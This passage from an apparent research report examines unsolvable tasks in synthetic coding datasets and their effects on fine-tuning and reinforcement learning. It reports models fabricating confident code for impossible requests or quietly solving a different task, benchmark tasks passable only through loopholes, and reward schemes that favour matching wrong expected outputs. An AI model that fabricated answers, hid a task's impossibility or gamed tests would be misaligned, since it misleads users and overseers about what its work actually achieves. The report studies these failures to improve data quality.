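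What the programs disagree about is more informative than how much they disagree. For the "minimum sum of factors" task described earlier, programs could split between two answers, each based on a sensible reading. Similarly, Ron and colleagues traced some of their failures to a specification that didn't say which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different results under the specification's rule for treating nearly equal numbers as equal. To recognise such cases, a person or a model has to read the programs in each group.

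A problem can be ambiguous even when all the models agree, since they may default to the same reading. A vote that stores only the winning output also discards the evidence of disagreement. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, an output can become the expected output with three votes out of eight or with all eight.

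## Telling an unsolvable task from a hard one

Every automatic check leaves some tasks for which no generated solution was good enough. KodCode discards a task after ten failed attempts, and other pipelines have similar rules. The number of sound tasks such a rule discards depends mostly on how good the solver is.

### What ten failures show

Suppose that a share u of the tasks are unsolvable and always fail, and that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is unsolvable after n failures is

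P(unsolvable | n failures) = u / [u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n].

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a solvable task on each attempt, it will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. In a set of 100 tasks, 10 of them unsolvable, the model will therefore fail every attempt on about 31 of the 90 solvable tasks, so only about 24% of the tasks it never solves are unsolvable.

| Success rate per attempt on sound tasks | Sound tasks that fail ten times (of 90) | Unsolvable tasks | Unsolvable share of the failures |
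|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.9 | 10 | 16% |
| 10% | 31.4 | 10 | 24% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 10 | 80% |

More attempts would help separate unsolvable tasks from hard ones if the attempts were independent. If each attempt at a solvable task had a 10% chance of success, 96% of the tasks that failed all fifty attempts would be unsolvable.

But a solver tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose its average success rate on sound tasks is still 30%, but it succeeds 60% of the time on half of them and never on the other half. Then it fails all ten attempts on 45 sound tasks, and only 18% of the tasks it never solves are unsolvable, down from 80%. With fifty attempts, the share would still be 18%.

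Real results look more like this second case. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model made eight runs at each of 128 tasks and failed every run on 83 of them. About 20% of all its runs succeeded, so if the tasks had been equally hard, it would have failed all eight runs on only about 21. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs between them at each of the 83 tasks and solved seven tasks, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper attributes these successes to luck, not to the modifications, and warns that "never" solved describes the runs, not whether a task can be solved.

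Using a better solver can reveal far more solvable tasks than extra runs can. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on contest problems. The model could reliably solve about 10% of them at the start and 70% at the end. Practising on those same problems probably helped, but at least 60% of them had looked too hard only because of the solver. Using a different solver also helps. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, the two leading models' scores had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Five failures by each of two such models are therefore better evidence of a fault in the task than ten failures by one of them.

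### What the failures turn out to be

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) looks for what was wrong with 125 terminal-agent tasks that no model had passed without cheating.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passes, the environment works and there is no sign of a shortcut | 78 |
| Solvability not confirmed | 21 |
| Broken reference solution, verifier or task files | 14 |
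| Environment failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploiting a loophole | 4 |

So at least 62% of these tasks seem to be hard rather than unsolvable. On one of the others, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work, and the task scored 0%, the same as a hard but sound task.

The proportions were different in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%, although three experts had approved every task when OpenAI built the benchmark. Failure was therefore a good way to choose tasks for review, but discarding all 138 would have removed about 56 in which the engineers found no material flaw. The flawed tasks were not necessarily unsolvable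 either, because a model can still solve a task whose tests reject some valid fixes.

Even the grading software can cause failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the benchmark's first version couldn't install its hidden tests if an agent had edited one of the same files. This alone caused 44 failed runs by two models. In the cleaned-up version, each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one frontier model, so if the tests match the task statements, none of the remaining failures can be due to an unsolvable task.

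### GPT-5 as a solver proxy

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, to screen for faulty tasks. It attempted each task once, and they removed the roughly 36.9% on which it passed no tests, reasoning that if such a capable model fails completely, the task statement is probably ambiguous or incomplete. They then compared four models on the remaining tasks.

| Model | Passed under a fifth of the tests | Passed every test |
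|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.12% | 23.66% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11.06% | 23.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.57% | 28.18% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.07% | 66.98% |

DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage in this comparison, since Wu and colleagues also say its figures come from solutions selected from several candidates.

The share of low scores falls as the solver gets stronger because it has two parts. If u is again the unsolvable share and h is the share of solvable tasks on which the model scores badly, the low scores make up

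u + (1 − u)h,

assuming that every unsolvable task gets a low score. A stronger model reduces h but can't change u. GPT-5 did better on at least three-quarters of the tasks on which DeepSeek-R1 passed under a fifth of the tests, so most of those scores were probably due to DeepSeek-R1 and not to the tasks. A newer model would probably bring the 3.07% down further.

The 3.07% figure leaves out the tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero, which is the main reason it isn't the rate of unsolvable tasks. The distribution is very different when those tasks are included.

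| GPT-5's result | Per 1,000 tasks before filtering |
|---|---|
| Passed no tests | 369 |
| Passed some, but under a fifth | 19 |
| Passed at least a fifth, but not all | 189 |
| Passed every test | 423 |

GPT-5 didn't fully pass 33% of the remaining tasks, but that isn't the unsolvable rate either, because it can fail a sound task through a single bug, a slow program or one wrong expected output. The expected outputs came from a vote among weaker models, so GPT-5 could fail a test with a correct answer if the vote was wrong. In the human audit, 12.7% of tasks had wrong outputs.

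A faulty task can also receive a perfect score. GPT-5 could have passed the faulty function-style tests, whose expected output was empty, by printing nothing. The formula's assumption fails for these tasks and for the impossible 12-number sorting task, which any competent program would pass. The low scores could therefore understate the unsolvable share as well as overstate it.

The 369 zeros are harder to interpret. A program with the wrong algorithm usually passes some tests. When Wu and colleagues tested their selection procedure on human-written problems, the wrong solutions it chose passed about half of their tests on average. A score of zero therefore suggests a problem that affected every test, such as an unclear output format, a broken set of tests or a response with no working program. The first two are faults in the task, which supports the decision to filter, but a task with either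 fault may still have a solution. Only an inspection of the discarded tasks, like OpenAI's, could show how many were sound.

### Asking a model to judge

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to show a model the task statement and ask whether the task can be solved. The meaning of "unsolvable" can vary between papers, however. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) tries to predict from a model's reasoning and internal activations whether it will fail, and calls questions beyond the model's ability unsolvable. The test set included 1,055 samples from LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from real contests and have known solutions. This method could save computing time, but it detects tasks that a particular model can't solve rather than tasks that have no solution.

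Older models were poor at identifying what was wrong with a task description. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) tested this with programming tasks whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. GPT-4 did best at sorting the descriptions into these three types, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect classification, 0 is guessing) of 0.55 on tasks from HumanEval and 0.45 on tasks from MBPP.

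In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge solvability for a whole training set. Their pipeline starts with an easy mathematics or programming question and asks a model up to eight times to make it harder. After each round, Qwen3-32B labels the new question solvable or unsolvable and gives a confidence score. The sequence ends at the first question that the judge rejects or that is easier than the one before.

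Three experts with PhDs checked a sample of the judge's decisions and found that 82% of the accepted questions were sound and 90% of the rejected ones were faulty. The paper gives the sample size as 200 in one place and 300 in another, and it has no separate figures for programming.

The share of faulty questions the judge caught depends on how many questions it accepted, which those two percentages don't show. It missed 17% of the faulty questions if it accepted half of all questions, and 44% if it accepted 80%. The second figure is probably closer, since the sequences average 4.2 rounds and each sequence can contain only one rejection. The generator's training may also have made faults harder for the judge to detect. During reinforcement learning, the generator received no reward for questions that Qwen3-32B labeled unsolvable, which could teach it to write questions whose faults Qwen3-32B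 misses.

The sound questions that the judge rejected were mostly too hard for it. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox", in which a judge of fixed ability will mistake some hard questions for impossible ones, and those may be the most valuable for training a stronger model. Of 26,122 questions labelled unsolvable, 64% were rejected for supposedly missing information or conflicting constraints. About 12% were rejected as overly complex, needing a specific capability or having no suitable algorithm, which fits this account because a judge could easily say the same of a question that is only difficult.

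One question that the judge rejected was arguably solvable, though the paper presents the rejection as a success. The question asks how many subsequences of a list meet six conditions on their sum and length. The conditions don't contradict each other, and the standard method takes about 1.8 billion simple steps for a list of 100,000 numbers, which a compiled program can do in a few seconds. A strict time limit might rule that out. The paper's other objection is that the answer is almost always zero for short lists, which makes the question dull but doesn't make it unsolvable.

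Zhou and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a task is unsolvable because one model can't solve it. About 4.2% of the problems their system generated were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. In their example, two restaurant chains choose sites on a road network shaped like a tree. Neighbouring sites can't belong to different chains, and sites two roads apart can't belong to the same chain. The program must find the largest possible number of restaurants, with at least one for each chain, and print every way of dividing that number between the chains.

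The first sample in this example is wrong. It gives a maximum of three restaurants for five junctions in a row, but four are allowed if one chain takes the first two sites, the other takes the last two and the middle one stays empty. No program can both follow the rules and match this sample, although correcting the sample would make the task solvable. The wrong answer may well have come from the model's faulty reference solution. A reader can easily confirm that the idea behind a problem like this is sound without noticing that the statement contradicts itself.

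Zhou and colleagues also compared model and human ratings of the problems' quality. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with one another, and o3's had a correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4o's but only 0.07 with the experts'. Agreement between the two models was therefore not evidence that either agreed with the experts. Quality covers much more than solvability, including elegance and originality, so o3 may be better at recognising impossible tasks than its correlation with the experts suggests.

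Judges can do more if they have evidence besides the task statement. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) builds software tasks in less common programming languages and first has a solver attempt each one. A judge model then reads the attempt, the test results, the reference solution and the statement, and decides whether the solver made a mistake or the task is defective. Defective tasks go back for repair, and a task enters the next stage only when three judge models have accepted it. The 237 tasks in the final selection needed 4.2 rounds of repair on average, and one needed 14. A rule that discarded failures might have eliminated most of these tasks.

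### Proving that a task is impossible

Failed attempts and model judgements are only evidence about whether a task is unsolvable. Certainty requires a proof, and the simplest is to show that an input the task allows has no valid answer.

If there are few possible answers, exhaustive search can find an input that has no valid answer. For Zhou and colleagues' example of two perpendicular segments, a program could search a 4-by-4 square. The square has 25 points with whole-number coordinates and therefore 300 possible segments, so the program can quickly check that none has a length of 6. If a model rewrote the problem without its guarantee that an answer exists, this search would prove the new version unsolvable. Finding an answer for every small input would not prove a problem solvable, because the smallest input without an answer may be larger than any tested.

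A task may be impossible because of the limits it sets, even when every input has a valid answer. *Under Pressure* (2026) uses four such tasks to test whether models admit that they can't comply. One is to compute the exact sum of an arbitrary list in constant time. As with the constant-time average described earlier, the result depends on every entry, but a program limited to a fixed number of steps can't read all of a long enough list.

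Such proofs depend on the task's exact wording. If the statement capped the list at 100,000 numbers, as contest problems usually do, an ordinary loop would finish within a fixed number of steps and so technically run in constant time. Another of the four tasks is to check whether an unsorted list contains an item "without scanning". Python's built-in index method does this in one call but scans the list internally, so the task is impossible only if that counts as scanning.

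Most synthetic tasks set a time limit in seconds, and there is rarely a proof that no program can meet it. Usually a developer knows only that nobody has found a fast enough method.

No general procedure can decide whether a task is solvable. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program p, one can set the task "print a number n such that p stops within n steps". To check an answer, a verifier only has to run p for n steps. The task is solvable if p stops, because a program can print a large enough number, and unsolvable if p never stops. A procedure that could decide whether any task is solvable could therefore also decide whether any program stops.

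With fixed limits on the input, the running time and the length of the program, one could in principle decide whether a task is solvable by trying every program on every input. But this is impractical, because there are about 10^198 possible texts of 100 keyboard characters.

### What formal specifications can settle

A formal specification replaces the English statement with conditions that a computer can check. A precondition P(x) defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition Q(x, y) defines which outputs y are correct for input x. A proof that some x satisfies P(x) while no y satisfies Q(x, y) shows that the task is impossible, and software can verify the proof. A program with a verified proof that it meets the postcondition for every permitted input shows that the task is solvable, without relying on a finite set of tests.

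Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean for *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. Models had to write a program and a proof for each of the 10,868 specifications that remained after compilation and quality checks. At least one of the nine models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The researchers knowingly included some incomplete and inconsistent specifications because repairing them is a normal part of verification work.

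The researchers then inspected five random successes for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or format. These proofs were valid, but for a different task from the intended one. For example, if a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program can satisfy it by always returning the empty list. The specifications also cover only inputs and outputs, so they omit any running-time limit in the original problem, which would make the constant-time sum an easy task.

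This inspection can't show how many specifications were impossible to meet, because it covered only successes, and any task with a verified solution is possible. The failures don't show it either, because a model can fail to find a program, fail to prove that its program is correct, or face a specification that no program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus, although all three versions came from the same originals.

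Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for the tasks about very large numbers, and each new attempt continued from the previous one and its error messages. The researchers note that a model may get stuck on a bad approach this way, so five failures could be little more evidence that a task is unsolvable than one failure.

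## What unsolvable examples do to supervised fine-tuning

No check reliably separates unsolvable tasks from hard ones, so most synthetic training sets probably contain some tasks with no solution. In supervised fine-tuning, the effect of these tasks depends on their stored answers, because the model learns to reproduce the answers and never runs the tests.

### How a stored answer changes the model

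A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the stored answer becomes more probable. For a statement x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, Wu and colleagues minimise the standard loss

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the statement and the answer so far. The formula has no term for correctness, so training raises the probability of a wrong answer in the same way as that of a right one.

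A training example changes the model more when the model gives its answer a low probability. If the model gives a token in the stored answer probability p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A wrong program that the model was already likely to write therefore changes it little.

For an unsolvable task, the stored answer can't be a correct program. It may be a failed attempt, a solution to a different task with no mention of the switch, or a statement that the task can't be done. A model could learn something useful from such a statement, but common filters remove it if it comes without code. Wu and colleagues keep only responses that contain a valid Python program. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) likewise required a block of code in every response.

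Some training sets do include answers of this kind. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach models about software they have never seen. For each real relation between two parts of the code, the researchers produced five paraphrased examples and one about something that didn't exist. The model that wrote the answers received a list of the real names so it could point out the invented one. These were short factual questions about code, though, and it is much easier to confirm that a name is missing than that an algorithm is impossible.

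### What the model could learn

The table gives constructed answers to four of the impossible statements used earlier.

| Unsolvable statement | Stored answer | Habit that training could reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Sort any 12 distinct numbers with at most 24 comparisons | Python's built-in sort | Ignoring a stated limit |
| Print the cost of an order using prices.csv, with no such file supplied | A program with made-up prices | Inventing missing data |
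| Rank words with sort_by_entropy from Python's statistics module | A program that imports the function | Calling functions that don't exist |
| Count the vowels in a word, with a sample output of 4 for "banana" | A correct program with an exception for "banana" | Adding exceptions to match a sample |

Only the program that imports sort_by_entropy is certain to crash, and a pipeline that runs its solutions would probably remove it. The other three contain working code. A model trained on them might still write good programs for ordinary tasks while becoming more willing to answer impossible requests confidently. Standard coding benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because nearly all their problems have solutions.

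An unsolvable task may also do no harm beyond taking the place of a useful one. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of that loss. Their model's score on the contest benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 43.7% with 32,000 training tasks to 62.7% with 200,000, or about 7 points for each doubling. At that rate, the score would be about 1 point lower if a tenth of the 200,000 tasks contributed nothing. Their reviewers found the same share of tasks ill defined, although many of those probably had a solution.

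The stored answers of reasoning models include long deliberation before the program. Wu and colleagues' answers average about 17,700 tokens, so a 500-token program would make up less than 3% of the text. Even if the program is wrong, much of the reasoning may still be worth imitating. But when the task is unsolvable, the reasoning might describe the fault and then proceed as if it weren't there, and training would reinforce that too.

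### Checked and unchecked puzzles in 2022

Haluptzok and colleagues ran an early experiment on the effects of including unchecked answers in training data. They used the programming puzzles described earlier, each of which has its own checking program, so judging an answer didn't depend on interpreting an English problem statement.

The researchers started from 155 puzzles written by people. They prompted OpenAI's Codex with samples of these, typically about 43 at a time, and it continued the list with new puzzles. A first filter removed about half of the new puzzles, including duplicates, puzzles that weren't valid Python and puzzles with trivial answers, such as any whole number from −10 to 100. Codex then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle. For the checked dataset, the researchers kept the shortest correct solutions, up to eight different ones per puzzle. For the unchecked dataset,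 they used Codex's solutions whether or not the solutions worked.

Each dataset had one million pairs of puzzles and solutions. The researchers couldn't fine-tune Codex, so they trained GPT-Neo, an open model, for one pass through the data. They then gave it 100 attempts at each of 228 human-written puzzles it had not trained on. The results for the largest version, with 2.7 billion parameters, were as follows.

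| Fine-tuning data | Pass@100 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked Codex solutions to human-written puzzles | 7.5% |
| One million checked pairs written by GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 20.6% |
| One million unchecked pairs written by Codex | 21.5% |
| One million checked pairs written by Codex | 38.2% |

Of the 228 puzzles, the untuned model solved 17, the model trained on unchecked pairs solved 49, and the model trained on checked pairs solved 87. Training on unchecked pairs nearly tripled the score even though many of the answers were wrong, perhaps because GPT-Neo still learned the puzzle format and many ordinary programming techniques. Checking the answers added another 16.7 percentage points.

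Every puzzle in the checked set was solvable, since a program had solved it. The unchecked set could also contain impossible puzzles, puzzles too hard for Codex and solvable puzzles with wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The unchecked solutions were also longer, so that dataset had 113 million tokens, compared with 98 million in the checked set.

Solvable puzzles weren't always sensible. In one of Codex's puzzles, the sides of a triangle must add up to 5, but the variable for this total is called "side", which confuses a side with the perimeter. The puzzle can still pass because a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 1 satisfies the checking program.

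### Comparisons with newer models

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) ran more controlled comparisons at the AI company Cohere, reported in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, usually on 70,000 synthetic examples and 70,000 contest-style examples from public datasets, plus a small share of data unrelated to code. They trained each version three times and averaged its scores across six coding benchmarks.

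In one comparison, researchers kept the problems the same and changed only the solutions. For each problem, they found one solution that did well on model-written tests and one that did badly. The better solutions passed 85% of the tests on average, and the worse ones passed 5%. With 41,000 examples of each kind, the model trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher than the model trained on the worse ones.

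This is good evidence that wrong answers do harm, but weak evidence about the effect of unsolvable tasks. The comparison included a problem only if the model writing the solutions could produce a solution that did well, which must have excluded most impossible problems. Any that remained were in both training sets.

Stricter checking didn't always help. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Gureja and colleagues had another model rate the problems' difficulty and found that the stricter rules removed a disproportionate share of the hard ones. To measure the effect of difficulty directly, they trained on two mixtures of the same size, in which solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests. Training on the mixture with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones gave a score 6 points higher than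 training on the one with 20% hard and 40% easy.

The quality of the tests mattered too. In one setup, the test writer saw a candidate solution and the existing tests, and had to look for neglected cases. Training on solutions that passed the resulting tests raised the score by 3 points over training on solutions that passed the simplest tests. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidates would fail added another point.

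Human experts reviewed the simplest test suites for 300 Python examples and judged only 21% both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. A filter that discards solutions for failing the model's tests therefore probably discards many correct ones, which limits how much it can help.

Two of the synthetic datasets described earlier also came with a fine-tuning comparison. When Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 64,000 examples with unchecked solutions, it scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench. When they used 64,000 examples with verified solutions instead, it scored 53.4%. This 6.4-point gain is close to what they got from doubling the number of tasks. Their verification can replace a wrong solution with a better one, but it also discards whole tasks, so the gain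 may come from either change.

McKenna and colleagues tested their Excel formulas in a similar way, with 6,440 examples in each set. The untuned 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46.95% of the questions in a benchmark of Wikipedia tables. Fine-tuning on unvalidated examples raised this to 52.11%, and fine-tuning on examples whose Excel and Python answers matched raised it to 54.93%. The unvalidated set gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, but it already excluded formulas that didn't run.

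Filtering may also matter less when a model can make many attempts. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes models to solve more problems within a given number of attempts. It reports that removing incorrect solutions from the training data improved pass@1 on three benchmarks but barely changed how many problems the model could solve over many attempts. That result comes from only one training run with the filter and one without.

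### When filtering lowers the score

Ahmad and colleagues got the opposite result with contest problems written by people. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 446,000 solutions, of which 151,000 passed the tests. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on all the solutions, on those that passed, and on an equally large sample of those that failed.

| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
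|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench and about the same on CodeContests. The failing solutions were for harder problems on average, which Ahmad and colleagues consider the likely explanation. Some may also have been correct, since Zhou and colleagues found that the tests in this collection reject 46.3% of correct submissions. Such errors probably explain less of the gain than this figure suggests, because Ahmad and colleagues describe their sample as solutions that failed every test, and one invalid test can't make a correct solution fail the others. However, a program can fail every test because of its output format, and the reasoning before it may still be sound.

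Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found no significant benefit from filtering answers. They generated 63,200 answers, applied one filter at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers that remained. For comparison, they also trained models on a random selection of the same size and on all 63,200 answers. On mathematics benchmarks, the model trained on the random selection averaged 64.8%, against 61.4% for the one trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini had judged correct. For code, the best filter was a small classifier that selected answers resembling DeepSeek-R1's, but using all the answers worked about as well as any filter.

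The code filters that Guha and colleagues describe mostly rely on GPT-4o-mini's judgement or on features such as length and language, although Gureja and colleagues cite the result as a finding about filtering with model-written tests. GPT-4o-mini may also have rejected many correct answers, because it was judging the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The result is therefore better evidence against using weak judges than against running tests.

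*Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learn to write tests. Its filter kept only test files that ran, passed more than 30% of their tests and covered more than 30% of the code's lines. The remaining examples were better but fewer and less varied, and the model trained on them didn't improve significantly.

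### How these results can all hold

A filter changes several things at once, and its overall effect is roughly

change in score = gain from fewer wrong answers + gain from fewer unsolvable tasks − loss from easier, fewer or less varied tasks.

The experiments differ in which of these effects can occur. The changes in the table come from different benchmarks, so only their direction is comparable.

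| Experiment | Change from using checked answers | Same tasks? | Same number of examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haluptzok and colleagues | +16.7 points | No | Yes |
| Gureja and colleagues, good and bad solutions | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | +6.4 | Not necessarily | Yes |
| McKenna and colleagues | +2.8 | No | Yes |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passed against all | −7.1 | No | No |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passed against failed | −5.3 | No | Yes |

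Better answers to the same problems produce a better model, but if the filter also removes hard problems, their loss can outweigh that benefit. This is possible on Gureja and colleagues' figures, which show a gain of 3 points from better answers and 6 from harder problems.

Checking probably helped so much in 2022 for several reasons. The checking programs were exact, so they never rejected a correct solution that finished within the time limit. GPT-Neo was a weak model with much to learn from each example. Its training answers were short programs, with no long reasoning to make up for a mistake at the end. Checking also didn't reduce the amount of data, since both of Haluptzok and colleagues' Codex datasets contained a million pairs. A developer with a fixed supply of tasks would have less data after checking.

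Variety can matter even when nearly every task is solvable. In another experiment, Guha and colleagues took questions from 27 sources, five of which appear earlier in the report. They had DeepSeek-R1 generate new answers and trained on 31,600 examples from each source.

| Source of questions | Origin | Average score on code benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenCodeReasoning* | Contest problems written by people | 27.5% |
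| KodCode | Synthetic, with a solution that passed tests | 23.9% |
| CodeContests | Contest problems written by people | 18.5% |
| OSS-Instruct | Synthetic, with solutions that nobody ran | 17.7% |
| APPS | Problems written by people | 15.6% |

*OpenCodeReasoning* draws on several collections, including APPS and CodeContests, so the three human-written sources overlap and should all contain very few unsolvable problems. Yet their scores differ by 12 points, and both synthetic sources score within that range. One likely reason for the gap is that Guha and colleagues repeated questions when a source had too few. A gap this large between sources can easily hide the effect of a small share of unsolvable problems.

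### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the share of unsolvable tasks, and no other published experiment appears to. A filter that keeps a task only when a solution passes its tests removes both unsolvable tasks and solvable ones with wrong answers. The gains reported for such filters therefore can't be attributed to removing unsolvable tasks, and the losses don't show that unsolvable tasks are harmless.

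Ou and colleagues extract function names from each problem statement and its answer, then check that every function exists and receives the right number of arguments. This can catch a statement that requires an invented function, but it also removes bad answers to good problems. Comparing models trained with and without such a filter would therefore not separate the effect of faulty statements from that of bad answers.

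A cleaner experiment would start with solvable tasks and make some of them unsolvable with small edits, such as lowering the limit in the sorting task from 30 comparisons to 24. The researchers would have one model answer every task, keep all the answers, and train models on several datasets of the same size, with, say, 0%, 10% and 30% of the tasks edited. They would need to test the trained models on both ordinary problems and impossible requests, since a model could keep its benchmark score while losing the ability to recognise an impossible task.

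The effect on ordinary benchmarks may be hard to detect. If unsolvable tasks only take up space in the training data, a 10% share would lower scores by about 1 point, by the estimate above. Wu and colleagues report a margin of 2.5 points either way for their 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, so a single training run for each share would not be enough to detect a drop that small.

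Such an experiment would also help assess the common practice of choosing tasks by reasoning length or rated difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that tasks that lead to longer reasoning make better training data, and Guha and colleagues improved their results by keeping the code questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. Both rules could favour unsolvable tasks, because a model may reason about an impossible task for a long time and a judge may rate it as very hard. *Refusing the Impossible* provides some evidence of such long reasoning. Two reasoning models sometimes used all 16,384 tokens they were allowed without giving an answer, and about four-fifths of these cases involved requests that were impossible in theory. Nobody has measured how many unsolvable tasks these selection rules keep.

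### How models respond to impossible requests

*Refusing the Impossible* also suggests what a model would write if a training pipeline gave it an unsolvable task. The models fabricated answers to just over half of the impossible requests, with rates ranging from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for the much older CodeLlama 7B. Most of the other responses were refusals. The rest were acceptable for other reasons, such as correcting a misspelled package name.

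The fabricated answers took several forms.

| Form of the fabricated answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Complete code with no warning | 66% |
| Code that follows an admission that the request may be impossible | 19% |
| Code that quietly solves a different task | 13% |
| A skeleton, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% |

These shares are approximate because the model that sorted the answers agreed with human reviewers on an answer's form only 67% of the time. About 43% of the fabricated answers would compile and run, with only a comment, a name or the explanation being false, so a pipeline that only ran the code would keep them.

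Uncertainty alone does not explain why the models were reluctant to refuse. The study paired some of the impossible requests with 91 solvable ones that differed by a small edit, and the models refused only once in 1,547 responses to the solvable versions. Models also caught obvious faults far more often than plausible ones. They fabricated an answer for 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript package with ordinary spelling.

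The wording of a request also had a large effect. Models fabricated answers to 64% of requests presented as work on internal documentation, 58% of plain instructions and 43% of requests from someone learning the language. Most training statements are written as plain instructions. The requests in each group differed, but the order stayed the same after the researchers controlled for the type of request.

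Models write the answers in most synthetic datasets, so fabricated answers to unsolvable tasks probably end up in training data. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the model that wrote most of Gureja and colleagues' synthetic data, fabricated answers to 53% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. But those requests were designed to mislead, and contest-style tasks with a subtle flaw may produce different rates.

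The benchmark can't show whether such training data caused the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers, fabricated responses to 68% of the requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size. The gap could have other causes, because the two models differ in many ways, and nobody has reported what share of either model's training tasks was unsolvable. A model could also learn to comply from ordinary data, in which almost every programming question has an answer.

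## What unsolvable tasks do to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from tests uses test results, not the stored solution, to determine which kinds of program the model becomes more likely to write. An unsolvable task may therefore have no effect or teach a bad habit, depending on which programs its tests reward.

### Scoring programs against their group

Most of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of programs, often eight, and the training system compares their rewards. The advantage of program i, which received reward rᵢ, is

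Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

This happens when no program can pass the tests and the reward is 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. All eight programs score 0, so the only effect is wasted computing. When NVIDIA trained the two reasoning models described in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), checking 1,024 programs took about nine minutes with 64 parallel processes, compared with four seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers.

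The result is different if the reward is the share of tests passed. For example, the task "given a number, print a divisor other than 1 and the number itself" is impossible when the number is prime. If three of the task's ten tests use primes, no program can score above 0.7.

| Constructed group of eight programs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two that handle every composite number | 0.7 | +1.38 |
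| Four that handle only some of them | 0.4 | 0 |
| One that handles very few | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| One that crashes | 0 | −1.84 |

Training pushes the model towards the partial answers that score 0.7. In this case, that gives it useful practice at finding divisors. But when the input is a prime, a program that reports that no such divisor exists scores the same as one that prints an arbitrary number.

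A response that only explains why the task is impossible can do worse than either. Wu and colleagues set the reward at five times the share of tests passed, or −2 for any response without code that compiles. If such an explanation replaced the crashing program in the table, its advantage would be −2.3, the lowest in the group. This kind of reward would discourage the model from saying that a task can't be done.

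Wrong tests can also affect a solvable task. Suppose two of ten expected outputs are wrong. A correct program scores 0.8, while a program that reproduces the two errors and gets the rest right scores 1.0. The model has no access to the tests, but its program may well match the wrong outputs by accident if they came from a vote among models that make the same mistake.

| Constructed group of eight programs | Share of tests passed | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
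|---|---|---|---|---|
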